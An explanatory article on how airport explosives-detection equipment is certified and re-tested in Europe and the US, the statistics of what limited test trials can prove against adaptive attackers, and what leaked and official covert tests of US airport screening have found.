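Manufacturers regularly improve their software and replace parts, and a full test of every change would be slow and expensive. ECAC therefore has three procedures:

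| Change | Procedure | ECAC's fee |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware that ECAC has not tested | Full test | €4,880 |
| Detection software only | Simulator re-test | €3,253 |
| Something that does not affect detection | Configuration change management | €1,627 for a review of documents, €4,880 if critical elements change |

In a simulator re-test, the centre runs the new algorithm on raw data from an earlier full test of identical hardware, without scanning any new bags. The old and new algorithms receive the same scans, so any difference in the results comes from the software rather than from how the bags were packed, though missing data or simulator errors can still affect the result.

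Even a perfect simulator would leave two problems unsolved. The first is that the recorded scans contain only the threats that the centre put through the machine the first time. ECAC reduces this problem by allowing a re-test only if the testing methodology is still the same as in the full test. The second is that a manufacturer that submits version after version may end up with software that works better on those scans than on new ones, especially since it learns its detection rates after each test.

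The third procedure requires somebody to judge in advance that a change will not affect detection. This is easy for new batteries and computer interfaces. It is harder for trays, and *Common evaluation process of security equipment developments*, an ECAC (2022) notice, mentions a protocol for deciding when two trays are equivalent. When the management group accepts a change, ECAC adds the date and the letters "CC" to the machine's entry. On 5 February 2026 it did this for seven entries from three manufacturers, and all seven entries name the same three trays. A mistaken judgement about one tray could therefore affect many machines.

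### When the standard expires

A result lapses only when the standard it is based on becomes obsolete, however old the machine is. The July 2026 list still contains two configurations that ECAC announced in 2010.

The EU phases in new standards by date of installation. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026), an explosives detection system must meet at least:

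- standard 3, if the airport installed it before 1 September 2022
- standard 3.1, if the airport installs it between then and 31 August 2027
- standard 3.2, if the airport installs it later.

This spares airports from replacing expensive machines whenever the requirements rise, but it also means that two terminals can lawfully screen for different things, depending on when their scanners were bought. As of July 2026, no configuration on ECAC's list had met standard 3.2, which becomes compulsory for new installations 13 months later.

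Once a standard has expired completely, as standard 2 did in September 2021, ECAC moves the configurations that met no higher standard to a separate historical list. EU countries are not allowed to use them, while ECAC only advises its other members not to.

Because each test result applies to one configuration, the same scanner can appear on both lists. ECAC (2025) includes Nuctech's XT2100HS among the equipment that meets only an expired standard. The current list has the same model at standard 3, with different trays but identical hardware, algorithm and operating concept. It also has the model at standard 3.1, with the original tray and a later algorithm. An airport with the unlawful combination could comply by changing either its trays or its software, without buying a new scanner.

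Delays in testing can postpone legal requirements for detectors. In 2023 the European Commission ruled that, from 1 July 2024, trace detectors deployed since September 2014 must detect certain chemicals as well as explosives. The deadline later became 1 October 2025, and the 2026 regulation moved it to 31 December 2026 because laboratories in ECAC's process had not finished testing the new algorithms.

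The August 2026 list of trace detectors from ECAC (2026) confirms the delay. It includes an additional standard, G1, which appears to cover the chemicals, since Nuctech's G1 entries list a "chemical library" alongside the explosive one. ECAC announced the first G1 results on 13 November 2025, six weeks after the deadline then in force. By August 2026, the list had ten G1 entries from six manufacturers.

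Most of these were for new software on models that ECAC had already listed. Smiths Detection's IONSCAN 600, for example, has G1 with algorithm version 24758-5 but not with 24758-4. The regulation that postponed the deadline took effect only in March 2026, so the previous deadline applied for nearly six months. For the first six weeks, the law required airports' trace detectors to find the chemicals, although ECAC had not yet announced any detectors that met G1. The new deadline is two and a half years later than the original.

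### Software that learns

ECAC now has a category for automated prohibited items detection systems, which look for weapons and other banned objects in images of bags, and its website has listed them separately since at least February 2026. The software has to recognise objects such as knives, which come in many shapes, rather than materials with known properties.

Developers often build such software with machine learning rather than by writing rules. They give a model many labelled images, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. To improve the model, they can add images and train it again.

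Retraining is hard to reconcile with a certificate for a particular version of an algorithm. When engineers change one written rule, they can often predict which decisions it will affect. But retraining can change millions of numbers in the model at once, so they can't assume that improving detection of one type of object won't affect detection of the others. Suppose the old and new versions each detect 90 out of 100 test items. The new version might still miss ten items that the old one caught, and a tester would discover this only by comparing the two versions item by item.

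Under ECAC's general rules, a retrained model would be a new detection algorithm, so it would need at least a simulator re-test and a new entry on the list. The management group normally allocates tests three times a year, although it can make exceptions for software. After the test, circulating, endorsing and finalising the reports can take up to about two and a half months. A developer who retrained every month would have several newer versions waiting by the time ECAC listed the first. The airport would have to run a frozen model that was somewhat out of date. A model that kept learning from passengers' bags while in use would have no fixed version to certify.

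### The National Research Council's plan

The FAA had a similar problem in the 1990s. It had certified the CTX 5000 by testing a single unit, and it needed to know that later copies would perform as well and keep doing so after years of repairs and upgrades. It asked for advice from a panel chaired by Harry Martz of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The National Research Council published the panel's advice as *Configuration Management and Performance Verification of Explosives-Detection Systems* (1998).

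The panel recommended using configuration management and performance verification together. Configuration management means recording exactly what each machine consists of and assessing every change before anyone makes it. Performance verification means testing whether the machine still works. The National Research Council's *Tools for Ensuring Operational Performance*, a chapter of the same report, explained that neither is sufficient alone. Tests are needed because records don't show, for example, that a part has worn out or that several harmless-looking changes have combined badly. When a test does show a decline, the cause is hard to find without knowing what has changed.

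The panel suggested ranking changes by whether they were likely to affect performance (Class 1), might affect it (Class 2) or were unlikely to (Class 3). Before making a Class 1 change, the manufacturer would have to agree with the FAA and the airlines on the change and on how to retest the machine. The FAA would have the final say. The manufacturer could make other changes without asking. But the manufacturer would also choose the class, and had an obvious interest in avoiding Class 1. As a safeguard, the panel proposed an audit by an outside body. ECAC is stricter, since its management group has to endorse even changes that supposedly don't affect detection.

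The panel was particularly worried about software because a company can change it easily, even remotely, and the airport or regulator may not notice. The National Research Council therefore recommended putting a unique version number inside the code itself and prohibiting uncontrolled changes to machines in the field. It also proposed that the FAA keep the scans from each certification test in a database and run modified software on them, much as ECAC's centres do today. The FAA would not release this database to anyone. Manufacturers would get a separate one, made from different bags, so that they could develop their software without tuning it to the test scans.

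For performance verification, the panel proposed seven levels of testing over a machine's life:

| Level | Purpose | Place | Test objects | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precertification | Is the technology ready for the certification test? | Factory | Test articles | Once |
| Certification | Does the design meet the standard? | FAA laboratory | Bags with real explosives | Once |
| Baseline | How well does an uncertified design perform? | FAA laboratory | Bags with real explosives | Once |
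| Qualification | Did the factory build this unit properly? | Factory | Bags with simulants, and test articles | Once |
| Verification | Does this unit still detect what it should? | Airport | Bags with simulants | Occasionally |
| Monitoring | Have its key measurements changed? | Airport | Test articles | Frequently |
| Self-diagnosis | Are its components working? | Airport | None | Continuously |

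The test objects become less like a real threat as the tests become more frequent. Even with simulants in place of explosives, running several hundred bags through a machine would disrupt an airport. A test article is simpler, and may be a block of known shape and density that shows whether the scanner's image is as sharp as it was at certification, but it can't show directly that the machine would detect a bomb.

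The panel wanted the FAA to connect these levels by using all three types of object during certification, while real explosives were available for comparison. Testers would then know what readings the simulants and test articles produced on a machine that had just passed. If a machine at an airport later gave a different reading for a test article, staff would test the machine with the simulant bags. If the machine failed and nobody could find or fix the cause, the airport would take it out of service. If several machines of the same version failed this way, the FAA would withdraw the certificate for that version everywhere.

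## What does a passed test prove when the attacker can choose the attack?

Every certificate is based on a limited number of trials with threats that the testers chose. Testers can therefore estimate a machine's probability of detection only with limited precision, and only for the kinds of attack those threats represent. Real detection rates are secret, so the calculations in this section use invented numbers unless a source is named.

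### Sixty trials without a miss

Suppose a detector alarms on all 60 test bags that contain a threat. Its true miss rate may still be above zero. A detector that misses one threat in 50 would catch all 60 about 30% of the time.

How bad could the machine be? Let *m* be its true miss rate. If the trials are independent, the chance of no misses in *n* trials is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally rule out any value of *m* that would make such a good result less than 5% likely. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies

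(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For *n* = 60 this gives 4.9%, so at 95% confidence, a perfect score in 60 trials is compatible with a machine that misses nearly one threat in 20. The 95% describes the method, meaning that a tester who always calculated the limit this way would set it too low at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this machine's miss rate is below the limit, because that probability would also depend on what the testers knew beforehand.

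Taking logarithms of the equation gives *n* × ln(1 − *m*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *m* is small, ln(1 − *m*) is close to −*m*, so *m* ≈ 3/*n*. This shortcut is called the "rule of three". After *n* trials without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3 in *n*, which is 5% for 60 trials.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths or complications from new keyhole operations. The paper applied the rule to published series of operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The true risk could have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

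Testers can also use the equation in reverse, to find how many trials they need. Gilliam, Leigh and colleagues (2009), in *Pass-Fail Testing*, give the formula *n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln *P*, rounded up, where *P* is the detection rate to demonstrate and *C* is the confidence level. At 95% confidence it gives:

| Detection rate to demonstrate | Trials needed, all without a miss |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
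| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

If the machine misses once, the second figure rises from 59 trials to 93. Gilliam and colleagues warn that testing against a requirement very close to 100% can take impossibly many trials, in which case testers need another way to verify the machine.

Trace detectors are often tested on only a few samples, and a good score on a small test proves less than it seems to. Lukow and Weatherall, writing at the Transportation Security Laboratory, discuss this problem in *Statistical analysis for explosives detection system test and evaluation* (2022). A detector that alarms on 18 of 20 samples has an observed alarm rate of 90%, but the result shows only that its probability of detection is at least 75%, at 90% confidence. Three alarms in three trials do not establish even a 50% probability of detection at that confidence.

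However, treating this upper limit as an estimate of the miss rate can be misleading. A detector with no misses in 20 trials has a limit of 14%, and one with no misses in 300 has a limit of 1%. An airport that read these limits as miss rates would conclude that the first detector was 14 times worse, although neither has missed anything. According to *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, using upper limits out of caution can backfire when later decisions rely on them, and it is better to combine the test result openly with whatever else is known.

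### The average and the weakest category

Suppose now that testers run so many trials that sampling error no longer matters. They find that a detector catches five categories of threat with probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95 and 0.64. They could summarise its performance in two ways:

*P*(average) = *w*₁*P*₁ + *w*₂*P*₂ + … + *w*₅*P*₅, where the weights *w* add up to 1

*P*(minimum) = the smallest of *P*₁, *P*₂, …, *P*₅

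With equal weights of 0.2, the average is 0.90. But an attacker who knows the five figures and can use any of the five categories will choose the last one, where the probability of detection is 0.64. The detector will miss this attacker 36% of the time rather than 10%.

The weights in the average are a forecast of what attackers will do. If the testers thought that only 2% of attackers would use the weak category, and divided the rest equally among the other four, the average would rise to 0.96 without any change to the machine. That forecast might be reasonable before anyone knows about the weakness. Once attackers learn of it, they have a reason to use the weak category more often. If they all use it, its weight becomes 1 and the average equals the minimum.

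The National Research Council's 1993 protocol relied on the average. Under it, the FAA should at least specify a weight for each threat and a minimum for the weighted average. The protocol included one worst-case idea, that the FAA should consider extra tests in the least favourable positions if a machine was sensitive to where the explosive was in the bag. *Overview of Deployed EDS Technologies* (Martz and Crawford, 2009) describes a US rule under which a machine must exceed one threshold in every category and a higher threshold on average. The category threshold is the one that matters against a well-informed attacker. The invented detector would pass an average requirement of 0.90 but fail any category threshold above 0.64.

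A category can meet its floor and still contain a weak spot. In a hypothetical example from Lukow and Weatherall, testers try two explosives on three surfaces, ten times per combination. The detector alarms 9 or 10 times for five of the combinations but only 4 times for the sixth. The pooled result of 51 alarms in 60 trials, or 85%, hides the weak combination. If the surface made no difference for that explosive, a statistical test shows that such uneven scores would occur only about 2% of the time. Lukow and Weatherall therefore say that testers should report that combination separately.

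Reporting each category separately requires many more trials. If a tester divides 60 clean trials equally among five categories, each gets 12, and the upper limit on the miss rate rises from 4.9% overall to 22% in each category. Demonstrating 95% detection in all five categories takes 295 clean trials instead of 59.

More trials of the same five categories don't limit the possible miss rate for a sixth. The formula assumes that every trial has the same probability of success, so it applies only to the kinds of threat tested. For an untested category, *n* is zero and (1 − *m*)⁰ equals 1 whatever the value of *m*, so the test cannot rule out even a miss rate of 100%. Engineers may have good physical reasons to expect the machine to detect the new material, such as a density close to that of a tested one, but that confidence comes from the physics rather than the number of trials. A high certified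 rate is compatible with results like the 67 misses in 70 attempts that covert testers reportedly achieved, because their attempts were not a random sample of the laboratory's trials.

### An attacker who moves second

Game theorists use Stackelberg games to model an attacker who studies the defence first. In these games, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower observes it and chooses the best reply. In security games, a branch of this research, the defender leads and the attacker follows. The minimum in the previous example is the simplest case, in which the defender commits to a detector and the attacker picks the category it detects worst.

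Unlike a fixed machine, guards can be unpredictable. Suppose one patrol protects two airport terminals and stops any attack on the terminal where it is. A successful attack would do 6 units of damage at terminal A and 2 at terminal B.

| Patrol plan | Attacker's best reply | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate between A and B each day | A, on a day when the patrol is at B | 6 |
| Choose at random, 50% each | A | 3 |
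| Always guard A | B | 2 |
| Choose at random, 75% A and 25% B | Either | 1.5 |

The last plan works best because it makes the two terminals equally attractive to the attacker (6 × 0.25 = 2 × 0.75). It works even if the attacker knows the percentages, as long as nobody can predict where the patrol will be on a given day.

Los Angeles International Airport began using software based on this idea, called ARMOR, in August 2007 (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008, *Deployed ARMOR Protection*). It first scheduled police checkpoints on the roads into the airport, and from November it also scheduled dog patrols in the terminals. The police had previously tended to alternate checkpoints, so one that was open one day would be closed the next.

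ARMOR calculates how often to use each combination of checkpoints or patrols, and then draws one at random. It allows for several types of attacker with different abilities and aims. In the largest version for the dog patrols, the police had 784 options. Each attacker could choose one of seven terminals or decide not to attack. The payoffs depend on the damage an attack would do and the chance of stopping it. According to *AI for Social Impact* (2020), the researchers set the payoffs after long consultation with airport safety experts, and ultimately tied them to the number of lives at risk.

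In the researchers' calculations, three dog patrols on ARMOR's schedule did better than six assigned to terminals with equal probability. But the researchers scored both schedules with the payoffs that ARMOR had used to design its own, so the comparison could not show whether those payoffs were right. Police made several arrests at ARMOR's checkpoints, typically of people trying to bring weapons into the airport by car. Pita and colleagues acknowledged that this was not a controlled experiment, and the police might have made the same arrests with another schedule. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016), a later review, describes evaluating such systems in the field as a major challenge, partly because practical constraints made direct comparisons difficult.

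Critics of the model object that real attackers are neither fully informed nor fully rational. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) point out in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that surveillance takes resources and that some measures, such as undercover officers, are hard to observe. An attacker might therefore act without knowing the defender's strategy, and in many games this changes what the defender should do.

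Korzhyk and colleagues proved that in one large class of security games, the best strategy against an attacker who watches the defenses first is also an equilibrium strategy against one who does not. The class includes games in which each patrol covers a single target, as at the Los Angeles airport, so the police there can use that strategy without knowing which kind of attacker they face. The result can fail when an attacker can strike several targets at once.

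The assumption that attackers are rational is harder to justify. *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) presents methods for defending against human attackers who reason imperfectly and have seen only part of the defender's behaviour. In laboratory experiments summarised in *Human-Agent Decision-making*, defenders did better when their models allowed for imperfect reasoning, whether the attackers were played by novices or security experts.

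For a detector, these objections mean that the minimum can be too pessimistic. An attacker may not know which category is weakest or may lack the skill to use it. If half of all attackers chose the weakest category and the other half chose evenly among the five, the detector would catch 77% of them, which is between the minimum and the average. But the average is reliable only if it rests on an accurate forecast of what attackers will choose. The minimum is guaranteed within the tested categories without such a forecast, because an attacker who chooses badly can only face a higher probability of detection.

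### Trying again

An attacker who can try more than once can succeed even if each attempt is likely to fail. If every attempt has a probability *P* of detection and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − *P*ᵏ. At *P* = 0.64, the chance of at least one success in three attempts is 1 − 0.64³, or about 74%. If an attacker could make 100 attempts, even a detector that caught 98% of threats would have about an 87% chance of missing at least one.

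Arrests change this calculation. A lone attacker who is arrested cannot try again, so the chance of success remains 36%. A group could send three people, but if it kept going until somebody got through, it would lose an average of 1.8 people first. The first arrest would also warn the authorities. If they responded with extra searches that raised the detection probability to 0.95, the group's chance of at least one success in three attempts would fall from 74% to 42%.

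The risk of being caught may also deter attackers. Suppose an attacker gains *G* from success, loses *L* if caught, and is caught with probability *P*. Attacking is worthwhile on average only if (1 − *P*) × *G* is greater than *P* × *L*, so *P* must be below *G* / (*G* + *L*). If *L* equals *G*, a detection probability above 50% should deter. If *L* is a tenth of *G*, the detector needs to catch more than about 91% of attacks. If *L* is zero, only perfect detection deters. This makes the problem harder for an AI safety classifier whose attackers can simply rewrite a blocked request. The calculation works badly for an attacker who expects to die or who, as Pita and colleagues note, may welcome the publicity even after being caught.

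The attempts may not be independent either. A detection rate of 0.64 could mean that the machine has a 64% chance of alarming each time it scans any bag in the category, or that it always alarms on 64% of the bags and never on the other 36%. In the second case, an attacker gains nothing by retrying a bag that was caught, but a bag that gets through once will get through every time. A test that scans each bag only once cannot distinguish these machines, although they give an attacker very different opportunities to learn.

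### Two layers of security

Airports do not rely on a single check. Pita and colleagues describe "multiple rings of protection" at Los Angeles, including vehicle checkpoints, police patrols and the screening of passengers and bags. Whether a second ring adds much protection depends on whether it catches the attacks that the first one misses:

chance that both miss = (miss rate of the first) × (miss rate of the second among attacks that the first missed)

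Suppose two layers each miss 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, the second also misses 10% of what gets past the first, so together they miss 1%. If every attack that gets past the first also gets past the second, together they miss 10%, and the second layer adds nothing. If the second misses half of what gets past the first, together they miss 5%.

These miss rates are still averages over a mix of attacks. If there are ten equally common types of attack, and two layers each miss one type completely and catch the other nine, each layer has a miss rate of 10%. If the layers miss different types, no attack gets through both, but if they miss the same type, an attacker who chooses at random gets through 10% of the time and one who knows which type to choose always gets through.

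Testers have to send the same attacks through both layers to measure the combined rate. Separate tests that found 10% for each could not distinguish between these cases. Two scanners that measure the same physical property are more likely to share a blind spot than a scanner and a dog are. Even very different layers may fail together if, for instance, both depend on the same tired officer. The officers behind a checked-bag scanner are not a second layer in this sense, because they see only the bags that set off its alarm.

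### The volume of false alarms

Nearly every bag is harmless, so even a modest probability of false alarm produces a very large number of alarms. According to the GAO, the TSA reported in September 2019 that it was screening about 1.4 million checked bags a day. Assuming 20% of them set off a false alarm, officers would have to resolve 280,000 alarms a day, or about 102 million a year. Even if one alarm a year came from a real bomb, the chance that any given alarm was the real one would be about one in 100 million. Martz and Crawford note that because most alarms are false, people in the field often use the overall probability of alarm as the probability of false alarm.

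In an early airport trial of the CTX 5000 SP, a version of the first certified scanner, staff took an average of 50 seconds to resolve each alarm, according to the 1999 report from the National Academies. At that speed, 280,000 alarms a day would take almost 3,900 hours of work. Staff worked faster in later trials, but the number of bags the airport could process still depended mainly on how quickly they resolved alarms.

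This limits how far an airport can fix a weak category by making the machine more sensitive. The detector described earlier catches 64% of its weakest category. If its scores follow bell curves with equal spread, as in the earlier threshold example, and its probability of false alarm is 20%, then lowering the threshold until it catches 90% of the weak category raises that probability to 53%. False alarms rise from 280,000 to about 745,000 a day. Detection improves little in the other four categories, which the machine already detected well. A separate check aimed at the weak category might cost less than the extra staff needed to handle these alarms.

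False alarms can also make a detector look better than it is. According to the 1999 report, the certification test counted a detection whenever a bag with an explosive in it set off the alarm, even if a harmless object was the cause. Suppose the machine recognises the explosive with probability *d*, and something else in the bag sets off the alarm 20% of the time, independently. The measured detection rate is then *d* + (1 − *d*) × 0.20, so a machine with a *d* of 0.55 scores 0.64. At an airport, an officer might examine the harmless object, find nothing wrong and send the bag to the aircraft. The National Academies panel therefore recommended that the FAA record, where possible, whether the alarm had identified the right object.

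A high false alarm rate also makes it harder to add threats to the detection list. The 2013 National Academies committee noted that the machines then in use were tuned to detect only certain explosives. It believed that reducing false alarms without missing more threats would make it easier to work on detecting additional materials.

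## What have covert tests at airports found?

In a covert test, a tester tries to carry a mock threat through live screening without the staff's knowledge. This tests the machine, the officers and the procedures together, whereas certification tests the machine alone. US testers have reported miss rates from 1% or less at some airports to 100% at others. Some testers set far harder tests than others did, so a miss rate means little without knowing who ran the test and how.

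### The FAA's routine tests

From 1973, the FAA made airlines screen every passenger and carry-on bag, and the airlines usually hired security companies to do it. FAA inspectors tried to get standard objects such as guns past the screeners, and the agency could fine an airline if its screeners missed one. The GAO reported in 2000 that screeners had missed 13% of these objects in 1978 and 20% in 1987.

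The most detailed official figures cover September to December 1986. According to a GAO fact sheet, inspectors tried 2,419 times to get test objects past screeners, who missed 496 of them. At 28 major airports, the detection rate ranged from 34% to 99%. In the worst of the nine regions, screeners missed 38% of the objects in X-ray tests, 36% in a small number of metal detector tests and 43% in physical searches, so hand searches there were no more reliable than machines. GAO did not validate the FAA's data.

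These tests were easy. To enforce its fines, the FAA used standard criteria that the screening companies knew (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2002). Inspectors had to place a mock bomb where the X-ray operator could readily see it. A 20% miss rate on these tests therefore suggests that screeners would miss well-hidden bombs more often.

In 1997 the FAA began keeping covert test results secret. *Most fake bombs missed by screeners* (2007), a USA Today story carried by AviationPros, reports that screeners missed about 40% of fake bombs in the late 1990s.

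### The red team and Bogdan Dzakovic

The FAA also set up a red team in 1990 in response to the Lockerbie bombing. Its four to eight agents travelled to airports in the United States and abroad and tried to imitate real attackers. The Transportation Department's Inspector General later reviewed the team's files and found high failure rates throughout its existence, but published no overall figure.

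The best-documented case is from Frankfurt in 1996. Testers planned 60 attempts to get a simulated bomb past the X-ray screening of checked bags on US airlines. Screeners missed the first 13, and the FAA paused the tests to let the airlines improve. When testing resumed a few months later, screeners missed the next 18, and the FAA ended the project. Missing all 31 attempts implies a true miss rate of at least 91% for such attempts, at 95% confidence.

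The Inspector General's staff blamed the machines, whose poor black-and-white images made it hard to pick out objects in a full suitcase. They said the FAA had expected bad results and wanted the data to persuade Congress to pay for explosives detection systems. Bogdan Dzakovic, who had joined the red team in 1995, blamed inattentive operators.

About a month after the 11 September 2001 attacks, Dzakovic filed a whistleblower complaint with the federal Office of Special Counsel. He accused FAA managers of suppressing the red team's results to protect the airlines. Dzakovic (2003) said in *Statement of Bogdan Dzakovic to the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks* that the team had breached security up to 90% of the time, and that more than two thirds of the guns in one national study got through. He also said that where an FAA field office reported a 90% detection rate at an airport, the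 red team would find a rate of about 10%.

Officials confirmed the direction of these claims but not most of the numbers. The Frankfurt figure is an exception, since Dzakovic's count of 31 out of 31 at "a major European airport" matches a letter the FAA's security chief wrote at the time.

In August 1999, the red team's manager told agents to contact FAA staff at an airport before testing its CTX scanners. Dzakovic said that the two airports he visited after giving notice detected everything. The manager said he only wanted to avoid wasted trips to machines that were out of order. The Inspector General found that failure rates rose slightly after the instruction, which is evidence that it did not improve the results. Dzakovic replied that most agents had stopped giving notice and that the test objects had become harder to recognise, either of which could have hidden any improvement.

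The Inspector General found no evidence of a deliberate cover-up, but found that FAA headquarters had not tracked whether anyone fixed the problems. In March 2003 the U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2003) told the President that the investigation had substantiated the complaint's central allegation, that the FAA had grossly mismanaged the red team and so endangered the public. The Office considered the department's answer on accountability unreasonable because the department had not identified the managers responsible. Dzakovic, whose complaint of retaliation was still open, said he had spent most of 2002 on menial work such as punching holes in paper.

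Official figures for European airports are scarce. The Frankfurt results cover US airlines' bags at one airport, and Dzakovic described "equally abysmal" results at another in 2000–01 but gave no number. Some countries did not allow the red team to test. The FAA and one of five countries the GAO had visited (Belgium, Canada, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom) jointly tested screeners in the US and in that country, using the same objects and procedures. The other country's screeners detected the objects at more than twice the American rate. The figures and the country's name are secret, but a detection rate cannot exceed 100%, so the US screeners must have missed more than half of the objects.

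### The leaked results of 2002 to 2006

After September 2001 the red team stopped testing, and the Transportation Department's Inspector General ran covert tests until the new TSA could take over. Most of what the public knows about the next five years comes from leaks. *Airport security has nowhere to go but up, experts say* (Government Executive, 2002) and a CNN report (2002) described the Inspector General's results, and *Airport Security Flaws Bring Criticism* (Los Angeles Times) described the TSA's first tests. *Airport screeners fail to see most test bombs* (The Seattle Times, 2006) reported results from Newark, and *Screeners Not Finding Most Fake Bombs* (SecurityInfoWatch, 2007) reported results from three large airports.

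| Date | Testers | Airports | Attempts | Missed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2001 – Feb 2002 | Transportation Inspector General | 32 airports | Not reported | 48% | Leaked |
| June 2002 | TSA | 32 airports | 387 | About 24% | Leaked; the TSA called it "accurate" but "incomplete" |
| Oct 2005 – Sept 2006 | TSA | Los Angeles | About 70 | 75% | Leaked, then confirmed |
| Oct 2005 – Sept 2006 | TSA | Chicago O'Hare | About 75 | 60% | Leaked, then confirmed |
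| Oct 2005 – Sept 2006 | TSA | San Francisco | About 145 | 20% | Leaked, then confirmed |
| 19 Oct 2006 | TSA | Newark | 22 | 91% | Leaked, not confirmed |

The 48% in the first row combines miss rates of 70% for knives, 60% for simulated explosives and 30% for guns. The tests in the first two rows were not comparable, so the much better result in the second row, only months later, is not good evidence that screening improved. The deputy transportation secretary told CNN that the department had chosen the smartest people it could find for the first tests and trained them aggressively to penetrate the system. In June, according to a retired FAA agent quoted by the Los Angeles Times, the TSA's testers were told not to make the dummy weapons hard to find. Most of the screeners worked for private companies in both periods.

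San Francisco's result stands out by more than chance can explain. Sampling error alone would give 95% intervals of about 65% to 85% for Los Angeles and 14% to 26% for San Francisco. San Francisco's screeners worked for a private company, and testers challenged them several times a day. Schneier (2007), in *New TSA Report*, quoted the TSA's conclusion that constant testing made screeners "more suspicious as well as more capable of recognizing (bomb) components". The TSA then introduced daily covert tests at every airport. San Francisco's screeners may also have known about the tests in advance. They had earlier received warnings of tests and used security cameras to follow the testers to the checkpoints, but SecurityInfoWatch placed that episode "in the past", so it may have no bearing on the 20% result.

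The TSA's head, Kip Hawley, attributed the high failure rates to harder tests. His testers had moved from complete mock bombs to small components, according to AviationPros. If so, the rise from 24% in 2002 to 75% in Los Angeles doesn't show that screening got worse, but the TSA also couldn't use these figures to show that it had improved.

The TSA did not confirm the Newark figure. Aviation Week's *TSA investigates Leak of Test Results* reported that the agency was looking for the source of the leak.

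### GAO's investigators

The GAO ran its own tests in the same period. Its March 2006 report is classified, but the TSA let the auditors disclose that investigators had taken prohibited explosive components through checkpoints at 21 airports without being caught. Unnamed sources told CBS News that screeners had failed at all 21. Homeland Security questioned the test's validity and called the threat hypothetical.

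The second investigation partly answered that objection. Between March and June 2007, two GAO investigators went through checkpoints at 19 airports with components for several bombs and an incendiary device. They had found the instructions in public sources and spent less than $150 on the parts. Tests at a national laboratory and with a local police organisation confirmed that the devices could seriously damage an aircraft. Officers never challenged the investigators over the components, even during closer searches.

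This result is official, but no miss rate can be calculated from it because the auditors did not publish the number of attempts. They said the 19 airports were not a representative sample, but they were confident that they could have got through at others. They noticed no difference between private screeners and the TSA's own officers, so private employment alone is less likely to explain San Francisco's good result.

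In most cases the officers appeared to follow their procedures and use the equipment properly. The investigators exploited weaknesses in the procedures themselves, which they had found in public information. Hawley told Congress that the agency already knew about its vulnerabilities. The Los Angeles Times' *Investigators recommend more airport security* reported that he preferred technological solutions because Americans dislike aggressive physical searches.

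### The 2015 audit

By 2015 the Inspector General of Homeland Security had carried out eight covert audits of passenger and baggage screening since 2004, but had published no miss rates. An audit in 2011 found vulnerabilities in the use of body scanners. In *Oversight of the Transportation Security Administration*, then Inspector General John Roth (2015) described a 2014 audit of checked-bag screening. Results had not improved since the previous audit in 2009, although the TSA had spent $540 million on equipment and $11 million on training in that time.

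The next audit covered body scanners, their automatic recognition software and the officers who respond to it. ABC News reported leaked results on 1 June 2015, before the audit was published. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reported that, according to officials who had heard the results, screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests with mock explosives or banned weapons. The article gave the failure rate as 95%, though 67 out of 70 is closer to 96%.

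The official summary, the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Covert Testing of the Transpiration Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes* (2015) (the misprint is in the original), appeared in September. It withheld both the number of tests and the results. Roth (2015), in *TSA*, gave Congress a little more in November:

| | ABC News | Inspector General |
|---|---|---|
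| Attempts | 70 | Secret |
| Result | 67 missed | "Disappointing and troubling" |
| Airports | "Dozens" | Eight |
| Testers | "Red Teams" | Auditors without special knowledge or training |

The two accounts probably describe the same audit. ABC's sources attributed the figure to a recent report by the Inspector General, and Roth told the Senate eight days later that his staff had just finished the fieldwork. In both accounts, the Secretary of Homeland Security demanded immediate changes after hearing the first results. But ABC's article was wrong about the number of airports and apparently about the testers, unless its sources had mixed in results from another programme. The same sources could also have got the 67 wrong. Roth did not correct it in public when he had the chance, but he could not lawfully have discussed the real number, so we can infer little from his silence.

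### What 67 out of 70 can show

If the leaked figure of 67 misses in 70 attempts is right, the observed miss rate is 95.7%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from about 88% to 99%. If the checkpoints really missed 88% of such attempts, there would be about a 2.5% chance of 67 or more misses in 70. At the upper end, a true miss rate of just over 99% would give about a 2.5% chance of 67 or fewer.

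A sample of 70 is therefore large enough to rule out that the checkpoints were performing well against these attempts and the testers were just lucky. Even at the favourable end of the interval, officers would stop only about one attempt in eight.

The sample is too small to compare airports. If the 70 attempts were spread evenly over eight airports, each would have had about nine. An airport that missed all nine could still have a true miss rate as low as 72%, by the same formula as for Frankfurt. Nine attempts per airport would reveal only very large differences, so Roth's statement that the results were consistent across every airport doesn't rule out smaller ones.

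The interval also assumes that the 70 attempts were independent. If the same few auditors repeated a handful of methods, the attempts would resemble each other and the real uncertainty would be greater. For example, one method that worked everywhere could produce dozens of misses. More importantly, the interval applies only to attempts like the auditors' own. It doesn't estimate how often passengers carry forgotten knives through screening, or how often a terrorist using other methods would succeed.

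### The 2017 audit

The DHS Office of Inspector General tested checkpoints again for an audit published in September 2017. The summary, *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017), reported vulnerabilities in the officers' performance, the equipment and the procedures, and made eight recommendations, but gave no figures. Members of a House committee called the findings disturbing after a private briefing in November. Fortune (2017) repeated an ABC News source's statement that the failure rate was "in the ballpark" of 80%.

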